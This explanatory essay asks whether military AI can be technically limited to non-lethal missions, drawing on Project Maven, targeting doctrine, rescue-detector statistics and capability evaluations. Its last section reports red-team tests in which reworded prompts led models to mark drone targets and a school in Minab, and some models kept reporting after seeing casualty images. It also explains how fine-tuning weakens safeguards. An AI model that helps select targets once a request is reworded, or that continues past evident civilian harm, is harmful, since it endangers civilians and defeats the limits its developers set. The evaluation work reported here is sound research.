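# Whether military AI can be technically limited to non-lethal missions

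## What it means to limit a military AI system to non-lethal missions

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence for many jobs that involve no shooting, such as watching a border, sorting satellite pictures, or searching for a pilot downed at sea. A *mission limit* is a technical measure meant to keep a system to missions like these. Contract clauses and orders, by contrast, work only while people obey them. The *supplier* is the company or state that built the system and set its mission limit. The *possessor* is whoever physically holds the device or the model inside it, which may be the buyer, someone the buyer passed it on to, or an enemy who found it. A mission limit has to work, and keep working even when the possessor is someone the supplier never chose.

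### A search drone and its parts

A coastguard or an air force might fly a small uncrewed aircraft to look for missing people. Its sensor is a camera, usually with a thermal imager beside it. A perception model labels the objects in each picture (person, boat, vehicle) and gives each one a position and a confidence score. Planning software works out where to fly next, and a data link carries pictures and detections to the ground and commands back up. The payload is whatever the aircraft carries besides its own equipment, in this case a life raft. An operator on the ground decides from the images that a warm shape in the water is a swimmer and sends a boat.

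The perception model is the part least like ordinary software, because nobody writes rules for what a swimmer looks like. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models are built. An image passes through layers of simple connected units. The early layers may pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections in response to the model's mistakes. These strengths, called *weights*, are a very long list of numbers that determines what the model does, and anyone who has the list can run the model and change it.

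*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of X-rays for a model that will work in a hospital. It changes the weights, so it can add an ability but also weaken a restriction that the supplier trained in. It costs far less than training a model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and they cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for one fine-tuning job at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A drone's perception model is usually far smaller than the models in both examples.

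### Where searching sits in the targeting cycle

In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The six steps are now doctrine, and *JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's joint publication on targeting, describes this *targeting cycle* as follows.

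| Step | What happens | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up something that may be a target | A possible target for closer study |
| Fix | Operators focus sensors on it to confirm what and where it is | Positive identification, and a location accurate enough for an attack |
| Track | Sensors keep it in view | An unbroken record of its movement, and an estimate of the time available |
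| Target | Staff check it against the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and choose a means of attack | A decision to attack |
| Engage | A unit receives the order and acts on it | The attack |
| Assess | Observers judge the effect | A first estimate of damage, sometimes a call for another strike |

The doctrine describes find, fix, track and assess as relying heavily on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and target and engage as relying heavily on labour, force and decisions. Four of the six steps are therefore mostly watching. *JP 3-60* notes that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the whole cycle alone. An aircraft with only sensors can still do the watching for an armed unit.

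### Three meanings of "non-lethal"

People who call a military system non-lethal may mean that it carries no weapon, that its output is never used in a strike, or that it lacks the ability to help with one. Much of the confusion about mission limits arises when people prove the easiest of these claims but advertise the system as if they had proved the hardest.

An inspector can see whether a system carries a weapon, which makes this test attractive to governments writing export rules. *Japan loosens long-standing curbs on arms exports* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that until 21 April 2026 Japan largely confined its arms exports to rescue, transport, surveillance, warning and minesweeping equipment. The Government of Japan's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) replaced those categories with a single division between arms and "Non-Arms". Equipment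 that cannot kill or wound people or destroy objects counts as "Non-Arms", and Japan may export it to any country, even one at war, although officials still examine exports case by case. The stricter examination and the promise of proper control after the transfer apply to arms in particular. On the face of it, the search drone with its life raft is "Non-Arms", because the classification depends on what the aircraft can do by itself, regardless of where its pictures go.

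The UK government made claims about both weapons and output for its surveillance flights over Gaza. In its *Statement on UK military activity in the Eastern Mediterranean* (2023), it promised that the aircraft would be unarmed, would have no combat role and would be used only to locate hostages. It also promised that only information relating to hostage rescue would go to the authorities responsible for rescue. The second promise was needed because an unarmed aircraft can still collect information for targeting. The flights used the Shadow, which Janes' *UK surveillance aircraft searching Gaza for hostages* lists as an intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR) aircraft. Outsiders could see that it had no bombs, but not what happened to its pictures.

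In August 2025 the Liberal Democrat defence spokeswoman, Helen Maguire, was still urging ministers to explain what they had done to keep British intelligence from being used in offensive operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK spy flights from Akrotiri over Gaza spark questions about intelligence sharing* (2025). The spy flights over Gaza stopped that October, after two years of questions about their scope, according to Harding's *UK air force halts spy plane flights over Gaza* (2025). The ministry maintained throughout that it strictly controlled what it passed on. That may well be true, but the controls it described relied on people and procedures, and it published no technical measure that an outsider could test.

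Project Maven is a plainer case because its unarmed software helped select targets for strikes. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. When Google's involvement became public in 2018, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that its technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only." On 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets (The National, 2024). BNN Bloomberg's *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes* traced those algorithms to Maven.

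This does not show that Google's own code was running in 2024. The software firm Palantir has developed the technology since, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it grew from sorting footage to recommending combat moves. Part of its job is still to flag objects in video for a person to look at. The current version finds and labels potential targets in live satellite or drone video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The software itself carried no weapon in either 2018 or 2024.

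The link between an AI system's output and a strike can also be lost. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, based on a joint investigation with the monitoring group Airwars, reported that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had played a part in the February 2024 strikes. The investigators identified a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, among the dead. If the command that carried out the strikes cannot tell whether the software contributed, a supplier on another continent has little chance of finding out.

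Analysts of military AI call software of this kind a *decision-support system*, meaning that it advises people, for example by proposing targets, without itself using force. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, contrast it with an autonomous weapon, which identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. They also point out that a system's function can depend more on its configuration, rules of engagement and chain of command than on anything inside it, which weakens both their distinction and definitions that rely on recognizing a system on sight. Their example is the US Patriot missile system, which has one mode that leaves the decision to fire with the operator and another that fires automatically. The search drone's function depends on where its data link leads, because the same coordinates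 can go to a rescue boat or an artillery battery.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, which they consider far more problematic. Yet they concede that both may make the same mistakes and be equally inaccurate, and that the difference lies in the significance of the output. This is a reason to doubt that an engineer could tell a rescue model from a targeting model by examining the model alone.

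The third claim, that a system lacks the ability to help with a strike, is the most demanding and the only one that would not depend on how people behave later. No useful search drone could strictly meet it, because finding a person and reporting the position is already part of targeting, and rescue and targeting require many of the same skills. A looser version is more promising, for example that a drone is good at spotting swimmers but very bad at telling a tank from a lorry. Experiments can show whether a supplier can build that gap in ability and keep whoever possesses the drone from closing it.

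### Who might turn the drone to targeting

A careless user is an authorised operator who has no plan to defeat the restriction. For example, someone from another unit asks for the position of a group of people the drone has just found, and the operator reads it out. An unauthorised user has gained access to the controls or a login without permission. They can do whatever the normal interface allows, probably for a short time, but usually cannot reach the weights. Modest obstacles may be enough to stop both. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users of publicly released models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the highly motivated minority.

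Anyone who captures the device or later receives it belongs to that minority. Their own engineers can work on it for as long as they like, and the supplier has no leverage over them.

The military that owns the system is a difficult case because it is also the customer. It has money, engineers, weapons to connect the drone to, and in most cases the legal right to use force. It may never have wanted the limit. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes terms that one large military buyer accepted. It lists three prohibitions, on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and the contract otherwise lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". None of these prohibitions limits the system to non-lethal missions, and helping an officer choose a lawful target appears to be allowed.

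### Running a model for someone, or handing it over

Under the same agreement, where the model runs matters more for mission limits than any detail of the model itself. OpenAI keeps its models on cloud servers. The department sends requests and gets answers, while the company runs its own safeguards, updates the classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and can terminate the contract if the customer breaks it. OpenAI does not put models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, and says this is because they might end up powering autonomous lethal weapons there.

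A supplier that hands over the weights gives up nearly all of this. Whoever holds the weights can copy them, run them on other machines and fine-tune them without the supplier seeing any of it. Bengio and colleagues treat public release as irreversible because taking a model down from a hosting website deters casual misusers but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved. The supplier also can't force anyone to install a repair. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a service that lets customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights.

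The search drone is hard to run under the service arrangement because it has to recognise a swimmer even when the link is down. It flies over water, behind mountains and sometimes through jamming. Wood and colleagues describe Ukrainian firms selling on-board autonomy because Russian electronic warfare cuts drones off from their operators. A model that works without a link has its weights on board, so whoever captures the drone may get the weights too, unless the hardware prevents them from being read.

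### Repurposing cost

No safeguard is unbreakable, and asking whether one "works" invites a useless yes or no. A better measure is the *repurposing cost*: the money, time, skill and data needed for the cheapest way of turning a limited system to targeting. If *c(r)* is the cost to a given party of taking route *r*, then

*C* = min *c(r)*, over all the routes open to that party.

A mission limit matters to the extent that it raises *C*, the repurposing cost. Making one route more expensive raises *C* only until another route becomes cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a captor could retrain the drone's model for $20,000 or replace it with another model for $30,000. A safeguard that raises the cost of retraining to $2 million raises *C* by only $10,000, because the captor can replace the model instead. If the captor needs only a target's position, and can read it off the screen and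 radio it to someone with a weapon, *C* is close to zero with or without the safeguard.

The difficulty of bypassing a limit depends on who is trying. An hour's delay may stop a careless operator but will not stop a state laboratory, so a claim that a limit makes lethal use harder is incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

When researchers defeat a safeguard for a certain sum, they show that repurposing the system costs at most that much, but a failed attempt shows only that the methods they tried were expensive. Bengio and colleagues complain that reliable tests of how well safeguards hold up are still hard to carry out.

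*Tamper resistance* is how much effort it takes someone who can change a model's weights to undo a safeguard. Most of the evidence on it comes from language and image models, not fielded military systems, and may not fully apply to those systems. A drone's perception model is small and does one job, which should make it easier to retrain than a large language model. But good images of military targets are harder to get than text, and a shortage of data makes retraining harder. Nobody has published enough about fielded systems to establish which effect is larger. Wood and colleagues set out only to describe what militaries use, but so much of it was classified or only partly disclosed that they had to rely in places on "educated guesswork".

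## How much rescue and surveillance share with targeting

How hard it is to convert a search drone to targeting depends on how much of the targeting work it already does. That work includes detecting, tracking, identifying and locating something. Rescue teams, intelligence analysts and strike cells (the staff who pick targets and match weapons to them) need all four, but to different standards.

| Function | Rescue team | Intelligence analyst | Strike cell |
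|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Miss as few people as possible, and put up with false alarms | Notice what has changed over a large area | Find possible targets |
| Tracking | Keep a person in view until help arrives | Learn patterns of movement over days or months | Keep the target in view, without a gap, until the weapon arrives |
| Identification | "A person" is usually enough | "A tank" or "a truck" is often enough | The exact type of vehicle, or whether the law permits an attack on this person |
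| Location | Close enough for a team to walk or sail there | Anything from a city to a building, depending on the question | Close enough for the weapon, and up to date |

### Where the needs coincide and where they part

Rescuers, surveillance analysts and strike cells all want a short list of places to check. Rescuers worry most about the people a detector misses, because mistaking a rock for a person leads only to an unnecessary look at a picture or, at worst, a wasted walk. *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024) sets two aims for a search detector: few missed people, and accurate positions for those it finds. Analysts have too many images to review. CSIS repeats an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Strike cells face the same problem.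 A supplier cannot remove detection from a search drone without making it useless for searching.

Tracking differs between these missions mostly in its timing. A coastguard crew watches a drifting swimmer until the boat gets there, while an analyst may follow a ship for weeks to learn its habits. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) lists this kind of long watch as one of two jobs that computer vision already does well, along with spotting changes across wide areas. A strike cell must not lose sight of its target just before an attack, because the target may leave and somebody else may arrive.

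Rescuers, surveillance analysts and targeting staff differ most in how precisely they need to identify objects. Pierson, who was director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes that an analyst can often stop at "tank" or "truck", whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Such fine distinctions require large sets of carefully labelled pictures, which are hard to get and go out of date as the enemy modifies or disguises its equipment. The ability to tell similar military vehicles apart is therefore the obvious thing for a supplier to leave out of a rescue system to make it less useful for strikes.

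A better label does not help much when the target is a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook that parties to a conflict must distinguish fighters from people who take no direct part in the fighting or no longer do, and may attack civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part. A person's status can therefore change while their appearance stays the same. The ICRC adds that even when the target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions.

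If a wounded soldier is lying in a field next to an armed one, a thermal detector labels both men "person". But a rescue team wants to find the wounded man, and an attacker has to spare him. The ICRC says that weapons built to select their own targets also struggle to tell civilians from combatants and to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

Rescuers and weapons operators both need to know where a person is. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) describes a typical drone search, in which trained team members go through the images and send the GPS position of anything promising to searchers on the ground. Nobody deliberately designs a search drone to give imprecise locations, even though searchers can cover the last stretch by eye and so can tolerate an error that would make a weapon miss.

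Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, argues that the same satellite image can serve a human rights report or a targeting map, and that much depends on how timely it is, how closely the provider tailors it to one side's needs, and whether an army builds it into its operations. A satellite company could therefore hold its pictures back for a month, which would make them less useful for striking an air-defence battery but still let them serve as evidence that a hospital was destroyed. The supplier of a search drone does not have this option, because the coastguard needs to know where a swimmer is now.

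### Nineteen people and forty-nine false alarms

Suppose a thermal camera picks out 1,000 warm spots on a hillside, of which 20 are people and the rest are things commonly mistaken for them. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) lists hot ground, hot rocks and hot or reflective branches as sources of confusion, and animals can also set off false alarms. Suppose also that the detector finds 95% of the people and wrongly flags 5% of the other spots.

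- People found: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False alarms: 0.05 × 980 = 49

Of the 68 alarms, only 28% are people. This is a respectable detector, and the share is low because there are 49 times as many other warm spots as people. In general, if *r* is the share of people that the detector finds, *f* the share of other spots that it wrongly flags, and *p* the share of all spots that are people, then

share of alarms that are people = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

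When people are rarer, a smaller share of the alarms are true. With only 2 people among the 1,000 spots, the same detector would give about 2 true alarms and 50 false ones, so less than 4% of its alarms would be true.

For a search, 68 alarms are a great help because the team checks 68 places instead of 1,000, though it overlooks one person. Tsourveloudis (2026) measured a similar ratio in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, when testing general-purpose detectors on aerial pictures of 80 kinds of object. The best detector gave 2.2 false alarms for every true detection. Tsourveloudis thought this might be preferable for search and rescue, since people can weed out false alarms but cannot recover an object that the software never flagged.

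A strike cell that attacked all 68 places would hit 49 places with nobody there and 19 people about whom it knew only that they were warm. The detector would produce a single false alarm if it wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the spots without people instead of 5%. Even then, the cell would not know which of the 19, if any, it could lawfully attack.

Nothing in the detector stops anyone from using it for a strike. Only the people reading its alarms can decide that 28% is good enough for a search but not for a strike.

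The invented rates are more favourable than many real ones. For *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) trained a detector that found 84% of the people in a standard set of mountain-search images, and 79% of its alarms were correct. They then ran it on 18,759 images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in Japan in April 2023. It flagged 1,377 images, and an earlier version flagged 1,522. People checked them all and passed four to the search teams. The software often labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people and missed members of the search party.

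More recent tests are better but still uneven. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) trained a standard small detector that found 54.5% of the people in thermal recordings it had not seen before, with about one false alarm in every seven frames. On colour pictures from new locations, thresholds set elsewhere produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. The same paper describes a police search in which fewer than 3.5% of the alarms from one type of software were correct. It also describes a drone that flew slowly at about 35 metres, combined thermal images to see past foliage, and found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. That is far better than the detector in the example, but the areas were small and the people kept still.

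Rescuers also have limited patience with false alarms. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021) warns that a supervisor under stress may come to mistrust and ignore a detector that raises too many. Suppliers therefore have a legitimate reason to reduce false alarms, but each improvement also makes the detector more useful to a strike cell. Rescuers tolerate more false alarms than a strike cell does, but a supplier cannot use that difference to limit the detector to non-lethal missions without deliberately keeping the rescue product bad.

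Some newer detectors can look for anything the operator describes in words, not just people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, want this for forest searches because a dropped jacket or bag can show where to look next, and nobody can list every possible belonging in advance. The flexibility reduces accuracy, at least from the air, where the best detector in Tsourveloudis's test found only a quarter of the objects. But such a detector has no fixed mission, even when a rescue team buys it.

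### How a detection enters a strike decision

According to Blanchard and Bruun, a decision-support system may point out relevant information, forecast events such as troop movements, or recommend an action, which includes nominating a target. A single product may do one or all of these. They divide targeting into four broad phases: setting goals, choosing targets and the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Decision-support software can contribute to all four, although its use in setting goals is still more of an aspiration. An autonomous weapon works only in the phase of carrying out the mission.

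The search drone's alarm could feed into the second or third phase without any change to the drone. According to CSIS, the US military's Maven Smart System draws a yellow box on the user's screen around anything computer vision detects in a live video feed. In public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one program.

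After the detector draws a yellow box and before anyone orders an attack, people have to make legal judgements. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025), an article on international humanitarian law, identifies three that depend on intelligence: whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack would be proportionate, and what precautions to take. Missed detections matter as much as false ones, because the one person the example's detector missed could be a civilian whom nobody counted when estimating the harm.

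Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from this software indirect. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something intervenes, but when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, somebody has to believe it and act on it before anyone is hurt. That person is a safeguard if they have time, other information and permission to disagree, but a poor one if they trust the machine more than their own judgement (automation bias). The software also influences which possible targets they look at.

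Accounts of how carefully people check AI output vary widely. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command told Bloomberg in 2024 that a human checks every step that involves AI, as BNN Bloomberg reported. An Israeli intelligence source, quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), described spending 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". The accounts concern different militaries and different software, and neither comes from an independent audit. Either way, the checking happens outside the drone, so a mission limit built into the drone cannot control it.

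### Project Maven

Maven is the best-documented case of image-sorting software that came to be used in strike decisions. When the Pentagon announced the project in 2017, it said the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects that the department needed to detect, 9to5Google later reported. Google confirmed its involvement on 7 March 2018 and gave an assurance of "non-offensive uses only", according to a company email quoted in eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images*.

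At the time, the digital rights group EFF called Google's role in Maven "murkier" than the company's description. It pointed to a letter from Google employees, which implied that the company was supplying expertise and engineers as well as open-source code. Google then decided to complete its September 2017 contract and seek no further Maven work. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that it could not control every later use of its technology.

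Google's phrase described the company's own contribution to Maven, and it may have been accurate. But according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon designed the project as a whole to pick out possible militant hideouts "for possible attack". That account dates from 2026 and may be influenced by hindsight. If it is right, Maven was a targeting project from the start, not a peaceful tool that was later diverted.

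By February 2024, when US aircraft struck the 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, American forces in the region had spent a year practising with the software. Moore said they began using it in real operations after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that AI had also helped them find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. She said Maven helped find possible targets, and people verified them and chose the weapons. Central Command had also tried software that recommended an order of attack or a weapon, but it "frequently fell short" of human planners.

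Two years later the software did much more. Defense One (2026) lists generating targets and matching munitions to them among Maven's core functions. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. In an earlier series of exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) lists strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine for which the military used Maven's tools to identify targets.

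None of this required high accuracy. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like western Iraq's, where the weather can quickly change the landscape. Airwars does not define accuracy, so the figure may not be comparable with the 28% in the worked example, and it does not show how the software performed on the night of the 2024 strikes. But it is a reason to doubt that armed forces will reject a detector because it makes too many mistakes. They can have people sort its alarms, as rescuers do.

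The published accounts of Maven describe no technical measure that restricted the software to non-offensive uses. After its employees protested, Google left the project and Palantir took over the work. A supplier's refusal can delay a military's work and raise its costs, but it restricts only that supplier, and another company may be willing to continue.

### Anthropic's tests of targeting and weapons tasks

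General-purpose language models can perform parts of the targeting cycle beyond recognising objects in video. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published on 10 September 2026, measures how well they do so. The company tested several of its own Claude models, whose weights it does not release, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The newest of the Chinese models was Kimi K3.

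Three evaluations dealt with finding people. In one, the models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person and sort people into categories of interest, across 200 tasks made from simulated posts. Mythos Preview did best, and Kimi K3 was about as good at linking accounts on the easy and medium tasks. A typical sample contained 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to read and assess one.

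The second evaluation tested how well models could tell where a photograph was taken. The models saw 6,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without location data or search tools. Anthropic compared them with human players using published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of street-level images. The median error was 151 km for players in the top 0.01%, 174 km for the division below them and 1,714 km for a more ordinary division. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and placed nearly a quarter of the pictures within 1 km of where they were taken.

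In the third, the models used a week of posts to try to work out where each of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users lived, this time with a search tool. Always guessing New York would have given a median error of 727 km. Anthropic checked whether the models had memorised the data, which has been public since 2010, and found no sign of it. At least one model reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home.

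Anthropic also had the models write flight software for a simulated small drone, with a fixed number of test flights to improve it. One task was to reach a vehicle that had already been pointed out. The table shows the share of simulated launches that hit the vehicle, beside the two sets of location errors.

| Model | Weights | Median error, photographs | Median error, home from posts | Hits, parked and easily visible vehicle | Hits, all nine settings |
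|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 37 km | 20.1 km | 70% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 47 km | 20.9 km | 53% | 10% |
| Opus 5 | Closed | 181 km | 21.7 km | 80% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | Closed | 384 km | 31.3 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 385 km | 26.4 km | 15% | 1.6% |

Another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, had a median error of 31.0 km in the test with posts. No model could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

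A second flying task was to drop a payload on a target, as people do with grenades from converted consumer drones. The open-weight model, Kimi K3, was much closer to the leaders on this task. With a stationary target, its typical drop landed within five metres on 83% of flights, against nearly all for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. With a slowly moving target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53% of flights and the three best models on between 69% and 77%. In the hardest setting, which added gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% and Kimi K3 on almost none. The accuracy achieved in the easier settings would also be useful to a coastguard, which has to drop life rafts near people.

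The last task was to navigate when GPS might be unreliable. Every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route with a clean signal. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 still finished within five metres on about a third of flights, while Kimi K3 typically ended more than 100 metres away. No model succeeded on the hardest route.

These scores are relevant to how hard it is to repurpose a search drone, even if the drone has no language model on board. Someone who has the drone but lacks a skill can seek help from a separately downloaded model, and no limit inside the drone makes that harder. On this evidence, an open-weight model already offers some help with finding people and with simple drops, but very little with hitting a moving vehicle.

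Anthropic gives several reasons for caution. The social media posts were artificial, and the GeoGuessr players worked with different pictures and could move around in the scene. The evaluations of finding people mostly covered large urban areas and did not test locating a position on a battlefield in near real time. An error of 37 km is remarkably small for a guess from a single photograph, but far too large for a strike. Anthropic tested the flying software only in simulation, with simplified graphics. It also did not measure how much the models would help an actual group, which would still need materials and equipment.

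Other features of the tests probably made the scores too low. The models writing flight software had no internet access and no human partner, and Anthropic restricted what models could search for when locating Twitter users. The company considers the flight results a minimum and expects open-weight models to catch up. It also sells access to closed models and uses the results to argue for safeguards on such services, including its own new classifiers for blocking weapons requests. It would therefore be useful for someone without that interest to repeat the tests.

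## Training a model to refuse targeting requests

Suppliers can train a language model to refuse requests that it could carry out. Many already do this for questions about biological weapons or hacking, so training a model to refuse targeting requests as well looks like a natural mission limit and an easy one to try.

A language model first learns from a large collection of writing to continue text, and at that stage it has no habit of refusing requests. The supplier then trains it to behave as an assistant. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, describe how safety behaviour usually enters at this later stage, through carefully chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with the reply the supplier wants, such as a polite refusal, and training adjusts the weights to make such replies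 more likely. In preference tuning, people or another model compare several replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The supplier hopes the model will also refuse new requests that resemble the examples.

Neither kind of training is meant to delete what the model learned earlier. If *ρ* is the chance that the model refuses a request, and *q* is the chance that its answer is useful when it does answer, then

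chance of useful help = (1 − *ρ*) × *q*.

Refusal training raises *ρ* and leaves *q* roughly where it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that *q* is 90% and the model refuses 95% of targeting requests. It then gives useful help with 4.5% of them. Anything that cuts the refusal rate to 10% raises this to 81%, although the model has learned nothing new. (Filtering the training data and unlearning are attempts to lower *q* instead.)

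Anthropic's tests of finding people and guiding drones mostly measured *q*, and the best models scored high on several tasks. Anthropic also reported that its threat intelligence team had found real users getting help from AI models with this kind of work, so any refusal training those models had received did not stop everyone.

### Recognising the purpose of a request

The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank enemy fighters as targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The purpose of that request is clear from its wording, but someone who uploads a satellite image and asks only which buildings have vehicles parked outside could be planning an evacuation or an air strike.

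A model's reply depends only on what it receives. If a coastguard and a strike cell send the same picture with the same question, the model is equally likely to refuse either one. Training it to refuse 90% of such requests from the strike cell would therefore make it refuse 90% of the coastguard's too. To treat the two users differently, the model needs other information, such as earlier messages or a description of the user's job, and in most cases the user also supplies that.

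Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators of military targeting systems should examine the model together with its data, operators, command structure and pace of work, because a model that does acceptably in a fixed test may behave very differently when people have to process thousands of its outputs under pressure. Whether a request is a targeting request also depends largely on these surroundings, which the model has no information about.

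The search drone's perception model receives no information about who is using it or why, and it cannot output a refusal. Refusal training is therefore an option only where the system includes a language model, for example to plan searches or to answer questions about what the camera has seen.

### The Vals AI tests

The most direct evidence on targeting refusals comes from *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November by the evaluation company Vals AI. Vals AI researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). They set three tasks to find out whether the models would take on a narrow role in a weapons system.

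For the first task, the researchers built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. They asked models to mark targets in pictures from attack, bomber and observer drones, using almost 200 camera views. In the second task, a survey, models reported whether people were visible in an observer drone's pictures. A strike followed each positive report, and the researchers then showed the models a picture of the result. The third task used real satellite images from 2024 and 2025 of Minab in Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

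*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models identified targets when first asked, and almost all did after the researchers reworded the request. Every model marked targets in the drone pictures at least some of the time, so the "about half" figure depends on how often a model must comply to count as willing. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) gives rates for several models and reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71% of the time. The table shows some of the results that Wilkins and EconoTimes reported for both wordings.

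| Model | What the model did | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Marked at least one target in drone pictures | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked at least one target in drone pictures | 6% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Marked the school in Minab | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked the school in Minab | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Marked the school in Minab | 0% | 41% |
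| GPT-6 Luna | Marked the school in Minab | 0% | 34% |

GPT-6 Astra's results on the drone pictures rose from 6% to 92%, which clearly demonstrates that refusal training affects a model's tendencies. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model must already have had the ability when it scored 6%.

The figures for the school need more care. Each wording was tried 32 times, so the difference between 69% and 72% for Opus 5.5 is a single trial, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. A model may also leave the school unmarked either because it declined the whole task or because it recognised a school. A model that recognised the school could still mark the military complex next door, so it would still be helping with targeting, though more carefully.

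The survey is the task closest to the work of a search drone. A rescue team would also ask "Is anyone down there?", so a model had little reason to refuse at first. Later, pictures of casualties revealed the purpose, but most models continued. GPT-6 Astra visited all 30 locations, and a picture of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted in its reasoning that one picture seemed to show casualties, then added, "that's fine, just report." Obscure purposes are therefore only part of the problem, because some models kept helping after seeing pictures of the consequences. Most of the models that did stop resumed after the request was reworded.

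No classifier blocked any of Vals AI's requests, although Anthropic had announced new classifiers two months earlier. The classifiers may have screened for weapons development and not for image labelling, but the result is still awkward for Anthropic. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic told TechCrunch the examples broke its rules and that it was working on more safeguards. OpenAI said it was updating its models' training to cover drones and drone software.

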